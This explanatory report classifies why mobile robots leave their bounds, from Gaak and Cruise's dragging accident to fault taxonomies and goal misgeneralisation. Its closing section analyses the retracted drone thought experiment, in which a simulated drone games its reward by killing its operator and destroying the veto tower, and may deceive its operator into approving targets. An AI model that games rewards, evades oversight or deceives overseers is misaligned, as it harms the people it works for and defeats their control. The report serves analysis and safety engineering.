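# Malfunction, mis-specification or defiance: classifying mobile robots' loss of control

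## What it means for a mobile robot to leave its bounds

A mobile robot is a machine that moves itself from place to place under a program's control. Examples include warehouse carts, robot vacuum cleaners, four-legged inspection robots, drones and self-driving cars. A robot's bounds are the limits of place, speed, force, task and command that its makers and users intend it to keep to. When a robot crosses those limits, the crossing alone is weak evidence of the cause. A part may have broken, the robot may have correctly carried out a bad instruction, a person may have been steering it, or it may have acted against an order it had registered.

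### Gaak

People still retell the case of Gaak, a small robot at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire. In June 2002 Noel Sharkey, the professor in charge of the project, left it unattended in a makeshift paddock for about 15 minutes. *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002) reports that Sharkey returned to find that Gaak had forced its way out. It had travelled down an access slope and through the front door to the main entrance to the car park, where a visitor nearly drove over it.

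The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, from March of that year, describes the Magna robots. Five large "predators" and six smaller "prey" shared an arena. The prey recharged using solar panels under bright white lights, and the predators caught them and drew the charge from their batteries. Settings that the team called genes governed when, where and how fast each robot moved. Every so often, the staff were to take the two robots with the most energy, copy half the genes of each into another robot, and let that one replace the weakest.

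None of this establishes why Gaak ended up in the car park. Higgens gives no sensor log, no description of the program that was running and no examination of the robot or the paddock afterwards. Sharkey's remark that the robot's ability to navigate out of the building had surprised everyone doesn't identify the cause. Several ordinary explanations fit. A robot that steers towards bright light might have headed for the daylight at the door. A robot that keeps driving and turns away only from obstacles it cannot push over will eventually leave a flimsy pen. *Robot on the run*, another version of the same news story, adds that staff had taken Gaak out of the arena for minor repairs, so a fault is also possible.

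A robot needs very little machinery to behave this way. In 1948 and 1949 Grey Walter built two three-wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, to show that a few richly connected cells could produce complex behaviour. ROS's *Machina speculatrix* (2021) describes how they could find their way to a recharging station by following light.

The headline's claim that Gaak had *learned* to escape has even less support. Selection at Magna rewarded energy gathered inside the arena, and nothing in the published rules rewarded leaving the building. Evolved steering may well have helped the robot along the slope, but that would show skill rather than an aim to escape. Later retellings added detail. A 2016 essay on the Oxford Politics Blog describes Gaak working along a barrier, finding a gap and crossing the car park to the M1 motorway, none of which Higgens reported. The essay concludes that learning machines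 are unpredictable. That may be true, but Gaak is poor evidence for it, since nobody showed that learning affected where the robot went.

### How a mobile robot is controlled

Listing what could have gone wrong requires a rough understanding of how such a robot works. Cameras, laser rangefinders, wheel counters or a satellite receiver supply readings, which software uses to estimate where the robot is and what is near it. A planner then picks a route or a next action. Motor controllers turn that choice into currents that drive the wheels, legs or propellers, and adjust those currents many times a second as the robot slips or drifts.

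Many robots also have a safety controller, kept separate from this chain so that it still works when the planner is wrong. This simple device cuts the power or applies the brakes when, say, a bumper switch closes or the robot exceeds a speed limit. The operator link carries commands to the robot and sends its status back to the operator.

An operator does not always control a robot's motors directly. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms* uses the term "indirect control" for cases where a drone pilot enters a waypoint and the onboard flight computer works out how to move the control surfaces. It also quotes the explanation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that even a wholly preprogrammed flight needs a link so that the pilot can take direct command to avoid a collision.

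Robots differ most in how the planner got its rules. In a hand-programmed robot, an engineer wrote them. If a rule makes the robot turn round one metre short of the gate, a second engineer can find that line of code and check it. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions. Its internal numbers come from training, so there may be no line about the gate to find. The Magna robots seem to have been in between, with a program that people wrote and settings that selection adjusted.

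Ronald and Sipper (2001) observed, a year before the Gaak incident, that engineers who borrow techniques from nature soon encounter behaviour that escapes or frustrates the designer's intent, and occasionally exceeds it. Their example was how a neural network generalises to inputs that were not in its training data.

In a language-model robot, a large language model (a network trained on large amounts of text) takes an instruction such as "check the back fence", together with camera images, and chooses the next action. Often it chooses from a short menu of skills, such as walking to a point or turning, and ordinary motor control carries out the choice. Unlike a hand-programmed cart, such a robot can misinterpret a sentence. Some of its bounds may also be given as sentences, which can be imprecise.

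### Bounds and loss of control

The bounds themselves are of five kinds.

- Place: a yard, a corridor, a block of airspace. Drones often have a geofence, which the Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2020) defines as an automatic limitation of the airspace an aircraft can enter.
- Speed, which may vary with place or with how near people are.
- Force: how hard the robot may push, grip or strike.
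- Task. A delivery robot that keeps to its permitted pavements at its permitted speed, but follows a pedestrian instead of delivering, has broken this bound and no other.
- Command: whose orders the robot takes, and how quickly it must act on them, above all on an order to stop.

The bound a robot crossed is easily confused with the reason it crossed it. In the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports*, the form American drone operators use to report minor trouble has entries for both. Three entries record only that the aircraft left its planned path, crossed its geofence or came down outside its landing area. Others name something that failed, such as the control station or the system for ending a flight in an emergency, and one covers security breaches. A single flight could well need both kinds of entry.

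A robot is out of control when it is outside its bounds and those responsible cannot promptly bring it back or stop it, so crossing a bound is not enough by itself. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), makes a similar distinction for drones. A drone normally flies inside a "flight geography", and a contingency volume surrounds that area. A drone that enters the contingency volume is always in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back or land it safely, but the operation still counts as in control while the crew can keep everyone out of immediate danger. Control is lost when the outcome "highly relies on providence" or when no contingency procedure can deal with the situation.

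EASA's definition of loss of control is somewhat broader than the one above. It includes any exit from the outer volume and any unplanned emergency termination of the flight within that volume. This caution makes sense for aircraft, which can fall on people, but it would be excessive for a cart that rolls two metres past a painted line and halts when someone presses the stop button.

A lost link is a still narrower event, a break in the command link that leaves the remote pilot unable to manage the flight. Drones carry preprogrammed procedures for this, and one that flies home as programmed after losing its link has stayed within its bounds. The FAA definition that the National Academies quote limits "flyaway" to cases in which the pilot cannot control the aircraft and it is not behaving in a predictable or planned manner, either because nobody set up those procedures or because the aircraft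 is not executing them. A fly-away is therefore one form of loss of control in the air, and a crash inside the permitted volume is another.

An aircraft can also run away without a failed radio or a decision by its computer. In July 2003 Magna lost a second robot, a 13-foot airship called a flyborg that had a computer for avoiding obstacles. *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway*, a forum copy of a news report, says that what it called a freak gust carried the airship off while two technicians were moving it, and that the centre had to alert two airports. In *Flyborg*, a message to a mailing list that same week, Seb (2003) described an escaped balloon "controlled by an onboard AI" but did not mention the wind. Anyone who read only that message could easily have thought the airship's escape was another case like Gaak's.

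In the mildest cases, a robot takes the wrong aisle, does no harm, and comes back when an operator calls it. Loss of control depends on whether somebody could correct the robot, not on how much harm it does. Lovin Malta's *Naxxar Woman Breaks Down Exactly How A Robot Escaped Her Home* describes a cleaning robot that started its scheduled 6 a.m. run while its owner was away camping. An automatic garage door with a history of trouble had opened by itself, and the robot went out through it into the street. The robot posed little danger there, but this was still a loss of control because nobody was there to stop it, and the article calls the woman its "now-former owner".

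### What was wanted, what was specified, what happened

Sorting such cases by cause requires comparing three things. Let W be the set of behaviours that the robot's makers and users wanted. Let S be the set that its specification allows. Let b be the robot's actual behaviour over the period in question, meaning its path, its speeds, the forces it applied and its responses to commands.

If b lies outside S, the robot malfunctioned. If b lies inside S but outside W, its behaviour was mis-specified, because the robot did what it was built or told to do and that was the wrong thing. If b lies inside both, there is nothing to explain. A malfunction can also produce acceptable behaviour, in which case b lies outside S but inside W. For example, a programmer might mistakenly send a robot out through a gate, and a battery fault might stop it a metre short, luckily keeping it within its bounds.

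The cleaning robot in Malta fits the mis-specified case. The garage door malfunctioned, but as far as the story goes, the robot worked as its makers designed it to. It started on time and drove wherever the floor was open, although its owner wanted it to stay in the house.

Safety engineers have long made the same two comparisons under other names. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks the specification against what people need. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes validating safety requirements as trying to establish that they eliminate or mitigate all the hazards. In the terms used here, this means trying to make sure S lies inside W. The work can grow because remedies bring hazards of their own. For example, a fire-suppression system added to protect an aircraft's electronics bay can itself malfunction.

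The gap between W and S also occurs outside artificial intelligence. In *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Alexander (2018) noted that the AI company DeepMind had begun to speak of "ideal" and "revealed" specifications. Alexander remarked that machine learning only adds new ways to produce a discrepancy that exists without it, and even without software.

The scheme is hard to apply because S is seldom a single document. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from Galois, a company that works on mathematical proofs about software, argues that most real systems have no formal specification but many informal ones, spread across design papers, user manuals and slide decks. A robot might comply with its manual while violating its design paper. For a learned policy, S has to include the objective and training that its makers gave it, and these can be a poor match for what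 they meant. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it is fairly easy to describe precisely which tiles of a picture contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks the designer's intentions are hard to express in precise mathematical language. W can also be hard to pin down, since a manufacturer and a customer may want different things. An investigator therefore has to settle whose wishes and which limits applied before asking where b falls.

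The word "malfunction" has both a broad and a narrow sense. The Civil Aviation Authority uses it for any condition in which operation is outside specified limits, whatever the cause. In the narrower sense, it means behaviour that departs from the specification because a part, a program or a link failed, which distinguishes a broken robot from one that somebody has tampered with. Comparing W, S and b is not enough to make that distinction. A stranger who takes over the operator link and drives a robot into the road may produce exactly the same path as a stuck steering motor, and so may a robot that registered the order to stay but went anyway for some purpose of its own. A verdict of malfunction is therefore provisional until someone has established whether any person or machine meant the departure to happen.

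### A patrol robot outside its gate

An invented case can test these distinctions. A robot patrols a rectangular yard, 20 metres by 30. Its bounds are the yard and a top speed of 1 metre per second. A guard finds it 4 metres outside the gate.

At its permitted speed, the robot needs about 36 seconds to cross the yard from corner to corner and at least 4 seconds to get from the gate to where the guard found it. If it kept to the speed limit, anyone watching had at least those 4 seconds to stop it before it got that far, and whether someone tried helps determine if this was a loss of control or a wrong turn. Assuming the owner wanted the robot in the yard, its position puts b outside W. Nobody has yet asked who opened the gate or checked the map and limits loaded into the robot that day. Without that map and those limits, the robot's position does not show whether b is also outside S.

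## Malfunction: the robot fails to do what it was built to do

Suppose the patrol robot had the right map and limits and was programmed to turn round one metre short of the gate, which someone had left open. If the robot ends up 4 metres outside, it has departed from its specification. It malfunctioned if the cause was a failed part, program or link.

### Fault, error and failure

Much of the vocabulary for robot failures comes from computer engineering, particularly from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. It lies dormant until something makes it produce an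 error, and then becomes active.

A loose wire could take the patrol robot from fault to error to failure. The wire is part of the wheel counter, which the software uses to work out how far the robot has driven. On smooth ground the wire keeps contact and the fault stays dormant. On a rough stretch before the gate, vibration breaks the contact for 5 seconds. The robot is moving at 1 metre per second, so the counter misses 5 metres. The error is the resulting position estimate in memory, which is now 5 metres behind the robot. The planner works correctly but uses this wrong estimate. The failure occurs when the robot drives past its turning point, and by the time the planner orders the turn, the robot is 4 metres outside the gate.

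An error need not lead to a failure. If a laser rangefinder had detected the gatepost and corrected the estimate in time, the robot would have turned where it should, and the loose wire might have gone unnoticed for months. When a component does fail, its failure is a fault for whatever depends on it, so the chain can continue beyond the robot. The counter's failure is a fault for the planner, and a robot that has left its post is a fault in the site's security.

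A robot can fail long after the error that caused the failure. In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) describe a bug they planted in ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. When the drone carried out a command to continue and change altitude, the program wrote data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The drone showed no visible problem until a different command, for placing a payload, read the damaged memory. Anyone who looked only at the moment the drone misbehaved would have blamed the payload command.

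Reliability engineers use the same words differently. They define a failure as the event in which an item loses a required function, and a fault as the state that follows (*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). Researchers in human-robot interaction have another meaning for "error". In *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) use it for a wrong action that comes from a lack of knowledge. An "error" given as the cause in an incident report might therefore be a wrong number in memory or a person pressing the wrong button.

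Avizienis and colleagues also use "failure" more broadly than this report uses "malfunction". They count a service as failed if it breaks the specification or if it follows a specification that did not describe what the system was for. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable", since people may recognise a bad specification only after seeing its consequences.

### Random and systematic faults

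The loose wire is a random hardware fault. Vibration, heat and wear will loosen some wires in a fleet of robots, and an engineer can estimate how many but not which robot will be next. A systematic fault is a flaw in the robot's design, program or manufacture, and it takes effect whenever the same conditions recur. If the wheel size in the program is a tenth too small, the robot will overshoot by about 3 metres on every 29-metre run towards the gate, and so will every other robot with the same wheels and program. Avizienis and colleagues similarly distinguish physical faults, which affect hardware, from development faults, which arise while people are building or modifying the system, though the two groups overlap.

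The two kinds of fault need different remedies. A second, identical wheel counter helps against a loose wire, because two wires seldom come loose at once and the software can detect that the counts disagree. It doesn't help with the wrong wheel size, because both counts go through the same wrong calculation. A backup can protect against a repeatable design fault only if it has a separate design.

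A systematic fault can still be very hard to reproduce. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault "solid" if engineers can trigger it at will and "elusive" if they cannot. They write that most design faults remaining in large programs are elusive, because only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them. From outside, such a bug looks much like a loose wire, since both cause intermittent failures. A program can even appear to wear out, because unreleased memory or accumulated rounding errors make it perform worse the longer it runs. So an engineer who cannot reproduce an incident has not shown that the hardware was at fault, and certainly not that the robot chose to do it.

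### Whether software can malfunction

Hardware can malfunction, but philosophers of technology disagree about whether software can. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) argues that, strictly speaking, it cannot. The paper divides malfunction into two kinds. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. The paper's example is a car's starter motor that has a few missing teeth and occasionally fails to start the car. An artefact *misfunctions* when it can do its job but has a harmful side effect that it need not have, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

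Their case against dysfunctioning software can be set out in five steps:

1. A particular copy of something dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one can justifiably expect of its type.
2. All copies of a piece of software carry the same design, so on sound hardware no copy can perform worse than the others.
3. If one copy does behave differently because of, say, a failed memory register, the hardware has failed and the software has not.
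4. If the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) introduced the mistake, the compiler is itself software, and the same reasoning applies to it.
5. What remains is a mistake that every copy shares. That is an error of design, and the designer is responsible for it.

Suppose a programmer meant to multiply two numbers but wrote an instruction to add them. On this view, every copy of the program works because it adds correctly.

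Floridi and colleagues treat side effects in much the same way. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online stopped several thousand computers from starting, because one of its files had the same name as the operating system's start-up file. Every copy of the update had this flaw, so there was no normal copy for comparison. They do allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense, if another type could do the same job without the side effect. This would hold even if there were only one word processor in the world, they argue, because a better one needs only to be possible. Even then, they attribute the problem to the design.

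De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind this argument: that software is self-contained, and that its engineer has complete control, through it, over what the machine does. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that building and running it involves many people and processes. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error.

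Robots give some support to this objection. Katz and colleagues point out that ArduPilot, the autopilot project that includes ArduCopter, aborts if certain events do not occur within set time windows. Two identical copies running on fault-free computers could therefore behave differently if one computer were much busier than the other. Floridi and colleagues could answer that a time limit too tight for a busy computer is also a design error. That would preserve the conclusion, but it would also count as a design error anything that a designer with perfect foresight might have prevented.

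The dispute matters less for sorting robot incidents than it seems to, because it depends largely on what one compares the program with. Floridi and colleagues compare each copy with the program as written. Judged against the specification instead, the program that adds when it should multiply has malfunctioned, and so has the patrol robot with the wrong wheel size. Their argument is still useful in practice, because if a flaw in the program sent one robot through the gate, every other robot with that program is suspect, and replacing the robot will not help.

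### How robots fail in the field

Early field robots broke down often. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) pooled 10 studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) used in search and rescue or military work. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and another followed 13 robots in regular use over two years. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, and the main causes varied from study to study.

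Carlson and Murphy sort failures by source. Physical failures arise in the sensors, control system, power supply, communications or effectors, which are the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings. Human failures arise in design or in use. An operator can make a mistake, by doing the wrong thing, or a slip, by trying to do the right thing but, for example, pressing the wrong button. They also grade physical failures by whether they ended the mission and whether the crew could repair them with the tools that travel with the robot. In a master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), Carlson classified 44 failures from 13 studies. Effectors and control systems were the most common physical sources, and slips were more common than mistakes. But Carlson picked the 44 as representative examples, so they give only a rough idea of how often each cause occurs.

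In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) pay more attention to the person next to the robot. They separate technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise when the robot deals with people, other agents or its surroundings. A robot that looks away from someone talking to it has had an interaction failure, although all its parts may be working. They also add two human errors that Carlson and Murphy had left out: lapses, such as forgetting to turn the robot off, and deliberate violations, such as driving it into a wall. Of the 52 studies they reviewed, nearly all dealt with technical failures and none focused on human error.

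A much larger set of cases comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that spends 120 to 200 days a year on scientific missions. *Failure Rates and Failure Reduction Efforts* (2018) analysed more than 400 of its dives from 2009 to 2016. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) later used reports of 445 dives to build a new classification, which counted any departure from the plan as a failure event. By that measure, 253 dives (57%) had no failures, 168 (38%) departed from the plan but completed the mission, and 24 (5%) ended early. Although 43% of dives had a failure event, about 95% of all dives met their main scientific goals, often because the vehicle or its operators recovered.

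The classification has three axes. The first is cause, with four categories:

- Software, such as a duplicate process that kept readings from reaching the navigation system.
- Hardware, such as a device that failed under pressure at depth.
- Environment, such as contact with the seabed or bad weather.
- Human, such as a plan whose data-collection points did not match the places the scientists cared about.

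The second axis, condition, covers the circumstances of a failure, including whether it was constant or intermittent and whether its apparent cause was the real one. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that always fails partway through a dive. Depth seems to be the cause, but someone may have set the sensor to switch off after a certain time. The third axis is effect. A failure can abort the mission, make the vehicle deviate, for example by veering off its path, or degrade it in ways that matter only later, such as draining the battery too fast.

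Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the cases from the written reports. They agreed fully on 264 of 387 cases, or 68%. The distribution of causes is approximate because the models disagreed on the rest and, even where they agreed, both may have misread a terse report in the same way. Hardware was the most common cause, but no cause accounted for a majority, and all four made up a substantial part of the total. Most of the failures were intermittent, while more than one in five were constant. Thierauf and Scheutz warn that establishing causes usually requires access to the running system, which a dive report cannot provide.

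Some of these failures are mis-specified behaviour and not malfunctions, as when Sentry surveys exactly the points in a wrong plan.

None of these schemes has a category for a robot's own intention. Avizienis and colleagues do classify faults by intent, but they mean the intent of the people who build, operate or attack a system. Their closest reference to a machine with its own purposes is a passing mention of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of the surprises that growing complexity might bring. If Sentry had ever left its course for a purpose of its own, the language models would have had to assign the dive to one of the four causes, most likely software. The absence of defiance from these tables is therefore no evidence that it never happened. The tables do show how common the ordinary causes are, and an investigator would have to rule out many of them before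 concluding that a robot veered off its path on purpose.

### Thrashing humanoids

A video that spread online in early May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, an adult-sized humanoid robot made in China, hanging from a crane in a factory with two men nearby. The robot suddenly flails its arms and legs and knocks over equipment. Heise's *Malfunction* explains that engineers commonly hang a humanoid from a frame during tests so that it cannot fall over and damage itself, and reports that the engineers switched this one off before it could injure anyone. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, reports instead that one of the men regained control by adjusting the support structure.

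The cause is even less certain. New Atlas raised the possibility that a humanoid tethered at the head might register a loss of balance and make drastic movements to correct it. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the malfunction to the robot's "auto-correction system" but names no one who had examined the robot.

The suggestion about balance is mechanically plausible. A balance controller measures how far the body is tilting and moves the legs to correct it. On the ground, the feet push against the floor, the body comes upright and the controller reduces its corrections. In the air, the feet have nothing to push against, so the tilt remains, the controller keeps correcting, and each swing of the heavy legs can tilt the hanging body further. However, a broken tilt sensor could produce much the same video, so the cause cannot be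 determined from the footage alone.

In another video, from July 2025, an H1 belonging to REK, a robot combat company, thrashes on its crane until the crane comes down. Dynamic Business quotes Cix Liv, who was handling the robot, as explaining that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, cautioned that the clip had not been independently verified.

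If Liv is right, people started a policy meant for a standing robot while this one was in the air. The robot looked badly broken, but this was probably not a malfunction, because no part, program or link need have failed. Under Carlson and Murphy's scheme, it would be a human failure. In the terms used here, the behaviour was mis-specified. But if the specification required the software to detect that the feet were off the ground and keep the limbs still, the software failed to do something it was built to do, and the robot malfunctioned.

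In August 2026 a humanoid thrashed on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, reportedly after its remote control failed. If the report is correct, the lost link was a malfunction. It could explain why the handlers were unable to stop the robot, but the thrashing must have had another cause, such as a damaged joint or a balance controller trying to right a body that was lying down. If the makers had specified a safe state for a lost link and the robot did not enter it, that was a further malfunction, but if they had specified nothing, the robot did not violate its specification by continuing to move.

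## Mis-specified behaviour: the robot does what it was told, not what was wanted

A robot can behave in a way that its specification allows but that was not wanted (inside S but outside W), even when no part, program or link has failed.

### Four forms of mis-specification

A rule can be wrong. Suppose the written requirements for the patrol robot put its turning point one metre beyond the gate, because their author used an old plan of the yard. The programmer follows them exactly, and the robot drives out through the gate every night. The robot would take the same path if the requirements had put the turning point one metre short of the gate and the programmer had typed the number with the wrong sign. That would be a malfunction rather than a mis-specification, because the program would depart from its requirements. An investigator has to read both the requirements and the program to tell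 these cases apart. An ambiguous sentence given to a language-model robot can have the same effect as a wrong rule.

Outsiders often can't make this comparison. In March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, collided with a San Francisco bus. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023) describes the defect as software that might wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses and tractor trailers. Either a requirement to treat every bus as one rigid block or a programming error could have caused this. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* lists the cause as not reported.

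A rule can also be missing. In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) described hazards that arise when an object a robot is handling interacts with another object nearby, and found that neither research nor the relevant standards dealt with them. For example, a household robot might have rules against bumping into people and furniture but none against putting a plastic tray on a hot stove, so it could melt the tray without breaking a rule. Missing rules are harder to find than wrong ones because there is no written rule to check. Ertle proposed general risk rules for unforeseen situations, but assumed that these might still be incomplete.

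Engineers who train a robot by reinforcement learning define a score, called the reward, instead of writing rules for its route. Training then adjusts the robot's policy to earn as much reward as possible. The reward is mis-specified if the behaviour that earns the most is not the behaviour the engineers want. Suppose the patrol robot earns one point each time it reaches a corner of the yard other than the last one it visited, and its owner wants it to go all the way round. A full circuit is 100 metres. At 1 metre per second, it takes 100 seconds and earns 4 points, or 144 points an hour. Shuttling along one 20-metre side earns a point every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. If we ignore the time needed for turns, a well-trained robot will shuttle and never patrol the other end of the yard.

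Even with a suitable reward, a robot can learn a goal its designers did not intend and pursue it skilfully. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the patrol robot earns its reward by returning to its charging dock, which always stands beside the gate during training, so that going to the gate earns the same reward as going to the dock. When the owner moves the dock to the back wall, the robot may drive smoothly to the gate and wait there until its battery runs out.

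*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without touching lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent solved this task consistently but got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read, so the researchers could identify the problem from the tree before they ran the new layouts. A revised policy then solved those layouts as well.

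*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk formally. Let α be the share of training situations in which the true goal and a substitute goal call for different behaviour, and β the same share once the robot is in use. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. If the dock stood away from the gate in 1 of 1,000 training runs, α would be 0.001. A robot that always went to the gate would lose only about a thousandth of its possible reward, so training would do little to correct it. Once the owner has permanently moved the dock away from the gate, β is 1.

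### Hazards with no fault present

The car industry has one standard for faults and another for hazards that arise without them. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out how to avoid and control random hardware failures and systematic failures in electrical and electronic systems. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explains that a car can behave dangerously even when it is free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. For instance, its software may be unable to perceive the surroundings correctly or may cope badly with variations in sensor readings. ISO adds that these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

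The standard calls such weaknesses functional insufficiencies and divides them into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as an incomplete rule about following distance that lets a car get too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Neither causes trouble until a "triggering condition" activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Developers are supposed to search for insufficiencies and triggers, change the system's design or restrict its use, test it in known and unknown scenarios, and keep monitoring it after release.

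An insufficiency of specification is the same as mis-specification. A performance insufficiency is harder to classify, because ISO counts as intended behaviour whatever the developer considers normal, given the limits of the technology. For example, a car might hit an obstacle that it could have avoided only by detecting it at 40 metres. If the maker specified that the sensor would detect obstacles at 30 metres, the behaviour b lies inside the specification S. If the maker specified 40 metres, the car did not meet its specification.

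ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but keeps the standards separate because the remedies differ. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the distinction is useful for other robots too.

### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise's best-known accident is a good test of this distinction. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the company's conduct afterwards and a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car.

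The Cruise car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan correctly. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's software recognised her only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the car reached her. It then detected only that something was in the road ahead. The car began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact and had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. Its left front wheel then ran over her.

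The software then had to choose a response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the cars pulled out of traffic after many collisions and remained stationary after others, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The system located the impact by checking where it had been tracking objects just beforehand. Exponent found that the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so it chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

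The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place. After stopping for about a twentieth of a second, the car set off with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her body's resistance made a wheel slip, and the mismatch in wheel rotation triggered a stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, when the manoeuvre was already under way. Nobody had ordered the car to stay put, so it did not disobey anyone.

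Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond implementation defects to what ISO calls functional insufficiencies.

It could still be called a malfunction. Cruise described the problem as a defect when it recalled 950 units of its driving software, and acknowledged that pulling over was not the response it wanted. If Cruise's specification required an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, the car failed to meet it. The stronger evidence is the map, which mislabelled a lane edge. That is an error by any reasonable standard for maps, so it looks like an ordinary systematic fault, even though Exponent listed it only as a contributing factor. With the correct label, the car would already have met the location requirement and would probably have stayed where it was.

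Mis-specification nevertheless explains more of what happened. A correct map or impact location would probably have prevented this particular dragging, but the design would still have allowed a car to move after hitting someone whose position it had not established. Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have fixed this because, as Exponent points out, the system already responded to every struck object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. The design lacked a rule to stay still until someone had confirmed where the person was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after such a crash. Standing still can also do harm, and Koopman thinks that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design. But a short wait would have protected the woman despite both the misjudged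 impact and the wrong map label.

The accident is therefore best described as a missing rule, exposed by a performance insufficiency and a map fault. That classification could change, because much of the material on how the car was meant to respond to collisions is redacted in the published analysis, and Koopman recommends assuming that both parts of the report present Cruise as favourably as possible. If the redacted material did require the car to wait, it malfunctioned. Cruise's remedy doesn't show which it was, since a software update could correct either a missing rule or a malfunction.

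### The drone that turns on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its operator in a simulation. The drone's task was to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option, according to the Royal Aeronautical Society's original summary, which Gizmodo reproduces. The operator sometimes refused the drone a target, "but it got its points by killing that threat", as DroneXL (2023) quotes Hamilton, so it killed the operator. Aviacionline recounts the next part of the story, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

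None of this happened. Hamilton later told the Society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction, in which he says "we've never run that experiment". The Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

Some arithmetic shows how the story's points could lead to the attack, though the story can't show how real drones behave. Suppose there are 10 missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would veto 4 of them. A drone that accepts the vetoes earns 60 points. One that kills the operator first earns 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan earns 50, but destroying the tower still earns 100.

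The result depends on four premises:

1. Destroying a site earns points, while respecting a veto earns none.
2. Silence counts as permission. If the drone needed an explicit "go" for each site, killing the operator or cutting the link would leave it with no permitted targets.
3. The drone needs permission to attack missile sites but can fire at the operator or the tower without it.
4. The drone can work out, or discover during training, that attacking the operator or the tower prevents vetoes.

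Only the fourth concerns the drone's abilities. The people who set the points and permissions chose the others, so this is a specification problem. The penalty for killing the operator fails because the drone can still get the extra 40 points another way. Requiring an explicit "go" would work better, since a drone without an operator would then earn nothing. It still would not make the drone safe, because a sufficiently capable one might earn more by deceiving the operator into approving extra targets.

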